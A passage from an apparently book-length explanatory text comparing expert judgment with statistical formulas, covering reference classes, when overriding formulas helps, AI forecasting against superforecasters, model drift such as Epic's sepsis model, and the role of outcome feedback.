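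Kun largely agrees but complains that the book never explains what that other expertise is. Kun also doubts that a clear objective is enough. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, have precise measures of success such as speed and memory use. Engineers still divide the work into stages and mostly rely on rules of thumb instead of optimizing a whole program at once, partly because users won't wait long for a program to compile.

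Open-ended work can also contain smaller predictions with a measurable outcome. Grove and Meehl observe that experienced therapists, when asked why they made a certain remark, typically say that such remarks usually work. Someone could record many such remarks and what the patients did next, and compare the therapists' expectations with a formula's. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no one who had tried to have a computer follow a session and advise the therapist from moment to moment, but they thought it foolish to reject the idea.

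To predict whether a therapist's remark will work, a researcher would have to define "work", perhaps as the patient continuing to talk or feeling less anxious the next day. A formula might predict either outcome better than the therapist does. The therapist and patient would still have to decide whether those are the right goals, and their answer might change by the next session.

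## Many similar cases, and the case unlike the others

Even when people agree on the outcome to predict, a statistical rule needs past cases that resemble the present one. The cases someone treats as similar are the reference class, and choosing a different class can change a person's estimated odds considerably.

Grove and Meehl use Meehl's own chance of dying within a year as an example. An actuary would start with the death rate for white men aged 75. Meehl had a heart valve damaged by rheumatic fever, which raised the figure. But he walked five miles a day, was not overweight and had quit smoking, which lowered it. An enlarged heart chamber raised it again. Each figure is the correct death rate for some group of men, and Meehl belonged to all of those groups.

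In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed basing a prediction on the narrowest class that still has enough cases for a stable rate. Grove and Meehl find this unsatisfactory because stability is a matter of degree. If 20 of 100 past patients died, the standard error of the 20 percent rate is 4 percentage points. If 2 of 10 died, it is about 13. The smaller group may resemble a new patient more closely, but its death rate is much less certain, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine where to stop narrowing the class.

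Reference classes shrink quickly as more facts are used to define them. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 groups, so Burgess's 3,000 parolees would have averaged about three men per group. Burgess avoided this by adding up points, which put men with different histories in the same class if they had the same total. A regression also pools the data. It estimates the weight for work history from all the men at once, assuming that regular work matters about equally whatever else is in a man's file. That assumption lets the formula make a prediction for a combination of facts that never occurred in the data, but the prediction will be wrong if the combination's effect differs from the sum of the effects of its separate facts.

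### The objection that every person is unique

Allport had objected that a particular delinquent is either certain to offend again or certain not to, whatever the group's rate of reoffending. Hill's reply implies that a doctor who relies on experience is also using a reference class. That class may consist of "only two or three cases" (Hill, quoted by Recht), and usually nobody has written it down.

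Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in their 1989 article that a rate is meaningful even for a single event, which someone could deny while accepting Hill's point. Their example was Russian roulette. Suppose someone has to play once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. Nobody would think the choice arbitrary just because the game will happen only once.

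The example also counts against Allport's argument about causes. Once the cylinder has stopped spinning, the shot is either certain to kill the player or certain not to, but the player doesn't know which, so the odds are still the best guide. Russian roulette therefore shows that rates matter to individuals. It doesn't show which rate to use, because the revolver has only one sensible set of odds, while a parole board could group the same man by his age, his offense, his work record or all three. Grove and Meehl call the choice of reference class a real problem, not a fallacious objection.

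### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example concerns a case that differs from its reference class in one decisive way. A sociologist has a formula that gives Professor X an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula omits broken legs because they are too rare to have been worth including, so relying on its prediction would be absurd.

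Each such fact may be rare, but there can be many of them. If 50 facts each turned up independently in one case out of 500, nearly a tenth of all cases would have at least one. Grove and Meehl accept this and reject the reply that rare facts don't matter.

They deny that parole boards and admissions committees usually face anything like a broken leg. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone agrees that a person in one can't get around. A therapist who overrides a formula because a patient seems to have a new sense of purpose may be wrong both about whether the patient has one and about how much it matters.

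When there are only two possible outcomes, an expert who overrides a statistical rule is right exactly when the rule is wrong. Overriding therefore improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, however accurate it is overall. For example, if a rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and an expert overrides it in 100 of them, accuracy improves only if the rule was wrong in more than 50 of those 100.

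| Cases the rule got wrong, among the 100 overridden | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy over all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (its usual error rate) | 20 | 80 | 74% |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 78% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 84% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

In the second row, the expert has the insight to find cases where the rule fails twice as often as usual, but overriding the rule still lowers accuracy. The expert may not notice, because the 40 corrected errors are easy to remember and the 60 new ones look like bad luck.

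An expert who can adjust a probability can improve on a formula in more cases than one who can only reverse its yes-or-no prediction. If a formula gives an 80 percent chance of success to people of whom only 60 percent will succeed, lowering the forecast to 60 percent improves the Brier score, although predicting failure would be wrong more often than right. The threshold for reversing a prediction also changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a violent offense is four times as bad as holding someone needlessly, changing "release" to "hold" is worthwhile when more than a fifth of those people would have offended. The expert has less to gain from such changes if the formula's cutoff already reflects that difference.

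Grove and Meehl conclude from the comparison studies that clinicians tend to be wrong when they override a formula. Clinicians and formulas are equally accurate in the cases where they agree, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in most of those, they would be more accurate overall, but the studies show they are not.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge that many disagreements between clinician and formula, perhaps most, come from the poor weights and inconsistency that the lens model measures, not from special facts. A few well-founded exceptions could be lost among them. If so, telling clinicians to ignore broken legs but otherwise carry on as before would make their predictions worse. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians should start from the formula and set a high threshold for overriding it. In 1996 they knew of no study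 that had addressed the question.

### When experts see the rule's answer

Some studies tested what happens when experts know the rule's prediction and are free to depart from it. Goldberg gave judges his rule's results for the personality-test profiles. Their diagnoses improved, but the judges would have done better still by always following the rule.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a second test, by Leli and Filskov, in which clinicians used intelligence tests to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A rule derived from earlier patients correctly diagnosed 83 percent of new patients. Experienced clinicians correctly diagnosed 58 percent on their own and 75 percent when they also had the rule's conclusion, which was a large improvement but still less accurate than the rule alone.

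If the diagnosis is treated as a yes-or-no question, the clinicians must have overridden the rule in at least 8 percent of cases to bring accuracy down from 83 to 75 percent. Overriding 12 percent of cases at random would have had the same effect. If they overrode more than that, they had some ability to recognize the rule's mistakes, but not enough to keep accuracy from falling. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a rule find too many exceptions to it.

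### The exceptions Meehl's side conceded

The same article lists situations in which an expert might still improve on a formula, including when the judgment is based on a theory. An engineer can predict whether a bridge of a new design will hold a given load because mechanics applies to all bridges. The theory replaces a table of similar cases, but it has to be well supported, and theories about why a particular person will offend or recover rarely are.

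Rare events are another exception, for the reasons the broken leg illustrates. Dawes, Faust and Meehl also mention overriding a formula because it leaves out certain values, though someone who does so isn't claiming to predict better.

The last exception is complex patterns among the cues, like those Goldberg's clinicians looked for, but there is little evidence that they give people an advantage. Some of the formulas in Grove's 136 studies let one cue change the effect of another. Excluding Goldberg's study, these formulas beat clinicians by only about two percentage points more than simpler formulas did. Computers have also become much better at recognizing patterns. Recht notes that in 1986 Meehl described machine reading of printed characters as barely functional, whereas language models can now process a patient's entire electronic record.

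Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, rely on these exceptions to argue that probation officers should keep a say in decisions about offenders. They accept that formulas predict better in nearly every setting, but they think an officer may notice something rare that the formula omits. That could be true, since the average American officer supervised about 46 people at the time and could learn a lot about each. But they cite no evidence that officers override a formula successfully, and they warn that decision makers in criminal justice tend to focus on information that doesn't predict reoffending.

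### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert can be less accurate than a formula and still have information that the formula lacks. Comparing their hit rates can't reveal this, so Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a different test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. The test pairs cases that have identical recorded cues and swaps the expert's predictions within randomly chosen pairs. If the expert knows nothing beyond the cues, the swaps should increase errors about as often as they reduce them. If the swaps nearly always make the predictions worse, the expert must have used unrecorded information to tell the paired cases apart.

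The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency rooms with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for blood pressure, pulse, hemoglobin and other findings. According to guidelines, a patient with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the doctor hospitalized a patient who later had a bad outcome or sent home a patient who didn't. A bad outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to the hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

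| Who is hospitalized | Share of patients hospitalized | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choices | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The cutoff of 7 produces the most correct decisions but misses more than a quarter of the bad outcomes, which few doctors would accept. The cutoff of 2 is a fairer comparison with the doctors, because it catches nearly as many bad outcomes as they did and hospitalizes far fewer people.

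The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical cues, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed errors in 2, and made no difference in the rest, mostly because doctors hospitalized nearly everyone. The doctors may have used information that isn't part of the score, such as whether a patient took blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse.

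One weakness is that hospitalization can affect the outcome. A borderline patient who is admitted may get a procedure they would not have had at home, and the study would then count the decision to admit as correct. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist decides on the procedure and that the data include patients who had to come back. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The test also can't identify what the doctors knew. If it was mostly which patients took blood thinners, a hospital could add that to the formula, and the doctors' advantage would shrink.

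No two X-rays are identical, so they require a more flexible test. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) group cases so that no model of a chosen kind can predict who within a group has the disease. They then check whether a doctor's judgment can. If it can, they use past cases to decide how much weight to give the judgment in that group; otherwise they give it none.

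Suppose half the patients in such a group have a collapsed lung. The best a model can do is give each patient a 50 percent chance, for an average squared error of 0.25. A doctor says yes for half the patients. Of those, 70 percent have a collapsed lung, as do 30 percent of the rest. Scored as predictions of 1 and 0, the doctor's answers have an error of 0.30, which is worse than the model's. But combining the two, by predicting 0.7 when the doctor says yes and 0.3 when the doctor says no, gives an error of 0.21, lower than either alone.

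On real X-rays, the models were more accurate than the doctors on average, but the doctors' judgments improved the predictions for nearly 30 percent of patients. The method can identify these patients in advance, which is more useful than learning afterward that doctors were sometimes right. The clinicians in Leli and Filskov's study made the final prediction themselves, whereas here the doctor's opinion is one more cue, weighted by a formula fitted to outcomes.

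*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the 2023 test to college advisers, whose task is to choose which students to help, not to make predictions. It checks whether, among students with the same administrative data, advisers' actions are related to later results. Such a relation is necessary to show that advisers use private knowledge to choose well, but it isn't sufficient, because the advice may have helped whoever received it.

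All these tests need many cases because they look for a pattern across pairs or groups. An expert's claim to special knowledge of an unprecedented case can't be tested on that case alone.

### AI forecasts of world events

Questions about world events seem to have no reference class. No one has a table of past cases for whether a particular ceasefire will last until March. The best human forecasters are often superforecasters, who earned the name through their records in forecasting tournaments. AI systems based on large language models now compete with them.

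The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its dataset questions are generated automatically from series with plenty of past data, such as stock prices and economic statistics. Its market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same for several systems, including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

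Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had argued a few months earlier that superforecasters kept a clear lead on market questions. They scored 80.3 and the best AI system 75.8, on a scale where always saying "50 percent" scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and the July results superseded those figures. Its complaints about the method are harder to dismiss. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, in a hurry and without working in teams, and the AI systems have answered different questions since, so ForecastBench has to estimate how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeated this objection after the July announcement, and the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round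 with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

The scores on market questions have another weakness, because forecasters were given the market's current price, which is itself a forecast made by many people. One older model, GPT-4.5, largely copied it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their near-tie is therefore weak evidence that either can forecast such events well without a crowd's opinion to start from.

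Tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoid the problem of the old human baseline because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots were 20 points per question behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best people still did slightly better as individuals, with four of the ten professionals ahead of every bot. In a separate open competition, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot was in first place in late August and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with a company that enters such bots.)

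By late 2026, the best AI systems answer ordinary forecasting questions about world events roughly as well as the best human forecasters. Matching these forecasters is a higher standard than the one in the comparison studies, because the experts who lost to Burgess's or Goldberg's formulas had shown no special talent for prediction.

### What takes the place of a table

These results weaken the requirement that someone must collect similar cases before a machine can predict. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Nobody has to decide beforehand which ceasefires count as similar or code their features.

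Past cases still matter. Language models learn from vast amounts of writing about earlier wars, elections and markets, and they can look up how often something has happened before. But the system now selects the reference class itself, case by case, and other people can't easily check its selection. In this respect it is more like an expert than like Burgess's points, so a tie with superforecasters is not another victory for statistical prediction in Meehl's sense.

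Judging a forecaster's skill also still requires many cases. Each question on Metaculus may concern a single event, but a season's questions add up to a track record. That record helps predict how well the forecaster will do on a new question only if the question is similar enough to the old ones, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters. Questions about causes are even harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the other party had won. The institute's researchers are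 trying to get around this with a computer strategy game, in which they can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on to see the effect.

Forecasts of AI progress are the clearest case of a good record that didn't carry over. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. A single miss like this would prove little, since one in 20 events given a 5 percent chance should happen, but errors in the same direction year after year are much harder to attribute to chance.

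## A stable relation between cues and outcomes

A formula's past accuracy is evidence of how well it will predict new cases only if the cues still relate to the outcome as they did before. Environmental validity can vary from year to year and from one hospital to another.

Cross-validation does not detect this problem when the test cases come from the same place and period as those used to build the formula. Sarbin's equation passed a harder test, on a later group of students. *Validation is not enough* (2026) argues that even testing a clinical AI system in a later year or at another hospital shows only how it performs under conditions like those of the test, and hospitals keep changing their practices and records.

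### Three kinds of drift

Researchers call it drift when the relation between cues and outcomes changes over time or between places, and they often use the word for changes in the cases themselves too. Suppose a parole formula uses a single cue, whether a man had regular work. In the original records, 500 of the 1,000 men did, and 20 percent of those 500 violated parole, compared with 50 percent of the others. The formula therefore predicts a 20 percent risk for men who had regular work and a 50 percent risk for men who did not.

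- **The mix of cases changes.** A few years later, only 200 of 1,000 men had regular work. More men violate parole overall, but the formula still gives each man the right risk.
- **The outcome rate changes.** Parole officers stop reporting missed appointments, and the recorded violation rate falls by 10 percentage points in both groups. The formula still ranks the men correctly, but every prediction is 10 points too high.
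- **The meaning of a cue changes.** A new clerk fills in the work histories by guesswork. The files still credit half the men with regular work, but 35 percent of each group violates parole.

| Situation | Violations, "regular work" | Violations, others | Violations overall | Formula's average squared error | Lowest possible error with this cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 20% | 50% | 35% | 0.205 | 0.205 |
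| New mix of cases | 20% | 50% | 44% | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Lower outcome rate | 10% | 40% | 25% | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Work entry is guesswork | 35% | 35% | 35% | 0.250 | 0.228 |

A board can't tell from the formula's error alone which change has happened. The error rises when the mix changes, even though no formula using this cue could do better. When officers report fewer violations, every prediction becomes wrong, but the error falls because an outcome further from 50 percent is easier to predict. When the clerk guesses, the total number of violations stays the same, so a board that watched only the total would not notice the change, even though predicting 35 percent for everyone would now be more accurate than using the formula.

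### How fast formulas decay

Recht writes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy in practice. Technology companies retrain theirs constantly, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. Part of Recht's evidence comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets. The models predicted the next day's weather or stock prices, flight delays, or how long hospital patients would wait for an examination. Thousands of times, the researchers trained a model on one year of data and tested it on cases from a later date. In 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, performance deteriorated as the model aged.

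The speed of the decline varied widely. Some models stayed accurate for years, and others failed abruptly after a long period of good performance. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year while a linear regression remained accurate. The 91 percent figure is therefore little help in predicting how soon or how badly a particular formula will fail. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) warns against reading it as the share of medical AI tools in its field that will degrade.

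A fixed formula's average error can be higher on later cases only if those cases differ in some way from the earlier ones, even if a chart of the outcome looks steady. Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome and concluded that drift in the data can't fully explain the decay, but data can drift without such changes. The practical warning still holds, because users may see nothing unusual before a formula starts to fail.

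Other medical studies found slower decay. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. The model predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026), a model that predicts death after surgery lost only a little accuracy in live use. The original data also included outpatients, so some of that loss may come from a different mix of cases.

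### Epic's sepsis model in other hospitals

The best-known failure in a new setting involves a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and released it in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported 0.63. The model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis,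 even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

The researchers changed the criterion as well as the site, though people often cite this result as a case of a model performing worse in a new place. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the drop came from the move to Michigan.

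A comparison of nine hospitals better isolates the effect of place. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters. The same model did worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

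The relation between a cue and an outcome can differ even between departments of one hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), 95.1 percent of the clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7 percent were in intensive care. Different numbers of patients could explain part of that gap, since small samples yield fewer significant results. Still, only the level of lactate in the blood was associated with sepsis in all nine departments.

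In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it. For each system, the study found the cutoff that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

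| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Cutoff needed (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, so the new version is clearly better. Local tuning may not be the main reason, because Epic also switched to a more flexible type of model and, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), trained it on the same clinical definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used for scoring. Even with tuning, a hospital can't use another's cutoff. With Emory's cutoff of 37, the University of Michigan would catch fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. In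 August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

### Equal weights in a new setting

Fitted weights are best for the place and period the data came from. Equal weights depend only on the direction of each cue, which is often the same elsewhere even when the best weights differ. Suppose two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, are on the same scale, and a researcher fits the formula 0.6X + 0.2Y at one hospital. The table shows how strongly that formula and the plain sum X + Y would correlate with the outcome there and at three other hospitals.

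| Hospital | Correct formula | Fitted formula | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6X + 0.2Y | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Slightly different | 0.55X + 0.25Y | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Weights swapped | 0.2X + 0.6Y | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Y reversed | 0.6X − 0.2Y | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Equal weights are slightly less accurate than fitted weights in the setting where the formula was fitted, but they lose no accuracy when importance shifts from one cue to another. They do worse than the fitted formula when a cue reverses direction, because they give the misleading cue more weight. They don't help when the cues stop predicting the outcome. In the hospital with nine departments, simple scoring rules lost accuracy where their components became weaker predictors, while machine learning models lost less.

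Forecasters can also compromise between local and common weights. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe Donald Rubin's 1980 analysis of 82 law schools, which predicted students' performance from college grades and an admission test. Rubin calculated weights for each school and then moved them partway toward the average for all schools. On new data, these weights generally predicted better than either the school's own weights from the previous year or the overall average. Each school's data contained useful local information, but also too much noise for its own weights to be fully trusted.

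### Whether experts adapt faster

Critics often say that formulas are rigid and that an expert will notice when circumstances change. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic offers some support for this. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who triggered Epic's sepsis alerts each day rose from 9 percent to 21 percent within weeks of the first COVID-19 case. The model could not recognize a new disease or switch itself off. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

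The nurses were right that alerts had increased, but the study didn't measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Noticing a change is also easier than knowing how to adjust a prediction for it.

One person usually sees too few cases to tell whether an outcome's rate has changed. Suppose a doctor treats 20 patients a year with a condition that leads to a complication in 10 percent of them, and the rate doubles. The doctor should see about four complications a year instead of two. But even if the rate had not changed, there would be four or more in about 13 percent of years. A hospital that pooled 1,000 such patients would expect 200 complications instead of 100, an increase far too large to be chance.

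Dawes and colleagues add that clinicians rarely check their predictions against what happened to patients years later. Those who do may rely on memory, which makes past predictions look better than they were. People can also mistake cases where a rule still holds for exceptions. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which people had to pick which of two baseball players had won an award, knowing that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. Those who knew more about baseball followed the rule less often and got fewer answers right.

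None of this evidence directly compares how quickly experts and formulas recover after a change. It suggests that people are better at spotting a new disease or a careless clerk, sometimes before any outcomes are known, while an organization needs pooled records to work out how the weights have changed. If new cases have nothing in common with past ones, neither method helps, as Recht says.

### Periodic re-testing

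Dawes and colleagues point out that a formula can be modified from feedback, so it is rigid only if nobody updates it. They recommend recording outcomes while the formula is in use, then checking whether its cues still predict those outcomes and whether the weights are still right. If staff think a new cue matters, even their own liking for an applicant, they can add it and see whether predictions improve.

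One of their methods tests whether the best formula changed at a particular date. With a single cue x, the analyst fits this equation to the old and new cases together:

outcome = a + b·x + c·D + d·D·x

D is 0 for cases before the date and 1 for cases after it. c is the change in the outcome when x is 0, and d is the change in the cue's weight. In the parole example, x is 1 for men with regular work and 0 for the others. If only the mix of men changes, c and d are both zero and the formula can stay as it is. When officers report fewer violations, c is −0.10 and d is zero, so subtracting 10 points from every prediction corrects the formula. When the clerk guesses, d is 0.30, which cancels the cue's original weight of −0.30.

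With real data, c and d are never exactly zero, so an analyst has to judge whether a difference is more than noise. Dawes and colleagues advise caution, and see Rubin's partial adjustment as a virtue for that reason. Using only the latest cases can make predictions worse. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a year, its errors varied more with the seasons and reached higher peaks. A longer history avoids this but may include outdated cases.

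Re-testing also requires recent outcomes, recorded the same way as the old ones, and these may arrive late. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this delay for a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. Their system monitored the model's predictions for unusual patterns without waiting to learn who had died. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests, for example. In a simulation that included the first months of the pandemic, updating the model when the system detected a shift worked better than updating on a fixed schedule or never updating, though the updates still needed recorded outcomes.

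Such monitoring can't fully replace checking outcomes, because the relation between cues and outcomes can change while the cues look the same. This would happen if the clerk guessed at work histories. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) reports that American and European regulators urge hospitals to monitor their models but don't specify how to detect drift, and that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to do it routinely. Even a hospital that records every outcome has to allow for cases in which its staff acted on a warning and prevented the predicted outcome.

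## Outcome feedback: who needs it and how fast

Outcome feedback is information about what happened after a prediction was made. Analysts need it to derive a formula, people monitoring the formula need it to re-test it, and experts need it to improve with practice, but they don't all need it equally fast. An expert learns best when the outcome arrives while the case is still fresh in memory. An analyst can use outcomes that arrive twenty years later, because the files preserve the cues as they were recorded. Someone monitoring a formula can also use late outcomes, but the formula's mistakes may go unnoticed until then.

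Fast feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for human skill. For deriving a formula it is mostly a convenience.

### Outcomes that take years

A delay in outcome feedback can matter little to an analyst. In Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a formula fitted to three pathologists' coded ratings predicted survival better than their overall ratings did. Dawes and colleagues note that the disease was fatal at the time because doctors had no treatment for it. The criterion was how long each patient had survived, so the record wasn't complete until the last of the 193 had died.

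A pathologist who hears of a patient's death eight years after reading the slide can learn little from it, because they have read thousands of other slides since. Other doctors treat the patient, so the pathologist may never hear of the death. The delay doesn't matter to an analyst once the outcomes are known, because a regression can use all the slides and dates of death at once. An analyst can also ask experts to rate stored slides after the patients have died, as long as nobody tells the experts how long each patient lived.

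Delay causes other problems for the analyst. Hodgkin's disease later became treatable, and a formula derived from untreated patients may predict poorly for treated ones. An analyst who doesn't wait for all the outcomes can also underestimate survival. Suppose half of all patients live two years after diagnosis and half live eight, and doctors diagnosed the same number every year over the past decade. So far, 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second have died. Those who have died lived an average of 3.2 years after diagnosis, but the average for all patients is five.

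Building a model of the judge, as Goldberg did from clinicians' ratings, requires no outcome data. The psychology department at the University of Oregon took a similar approach to graduate admissions. A cutoff based on grades and test scores would have eliminated 55 percent of the applicants the admissions committee rejected and none of those it accepted. Dawes tested the cutoff the next year by telling the committee that it would see only applicants who had passed, then including some who had failed but had other strengths. The committee didn't notice, and it rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission.

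That test took one admissions season, whereas waiting to see who succeeded in graduate school would have taken years. It showed that the cutoff could do part of the committee's work, but not whether the committee was right about the applicants it turned down.

### Four thousand practice judgments

Judges given immediate feedback still did worse than a formula in a study by Leonard Rorer and Goldberg, which suggests that slow feedback is not the main reason experts lose to formulas. The judges had to distinguish psychosis from neurosis using personality-test profiles, as clinicians had done before them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl report in their 1989 article that the judges practiced on 300 new profiles, with the correct diagnosis printed on the back, until they had made 4,000 judgments. None of them reached the 70 percent accuracy of Goldberg's rule on the test cases.

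One likely reason is that the answers were fast but hard to learn from. From the diagnosis on the back, a judge could see whether the answer was right, but not which of the 11 scores had been misleading. Even a judge who followed Goldberg's rule perfectly would have been wrong on three profiles out of ten and might have abandoned the rule because of it. A judge comparing two ways of reading the profiles, one right 65 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, would need to try each on about 700 profiles, and keep a tally, to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. The judges also saw the same 300 profiles repeatedly, so they may have partly learned to recognize those patients.

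The same packet would have been far more useful to an analyst. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitting weights to 11 scores takes 165 to 220 cases. The packet had 300, and an analyst would have needed each profile only once.

Fast feedback can still help people a great deal, though perhaps not by teaching them to weigh cues. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed up an experiment in which people recruited online had predicted rearrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. Those people were told the right answer after every prediction, but parole boards and judges aren't. The follow-up therefore randomly assigned participants to get immediate feedback or none. Everyone read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and estimated each one's chance of rearrest within two years. The table shows how often their predictions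 were right in two of the four sets of cases. For people with feedback, it counts only the last ten predictions, to allow for learning.

| Who predicts | Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | Rearrest for a violent crime (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Regression on the same facts | 68% | 89% |
| The more common outcome for everyone | 52% | 89% |

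Feedback made little difference when about half of the defendants were rearrested, and a large difference when few were. The researchers had repeatedly told all participants how common rearrest was, but those without feedback still greatly overestimated the risk. Participants with feedback apparently learned from experience to predict rearrest less often, but they would have been right more often if they had predicted that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime.

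The experiment doesn't show whether feedback also helped people tell riskier defendants from safer ones. Lin and colleagues compared rankings only for people without feedback, because those with feedback kept changing how they used the scale. The participants also weren't professionals, and 50 cases is far fewer than a professional would see in a career. In the other two sets of cases, from two American states, people again did worse than the tool and the regression, with or without feedback.

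### Kind and wicked environments

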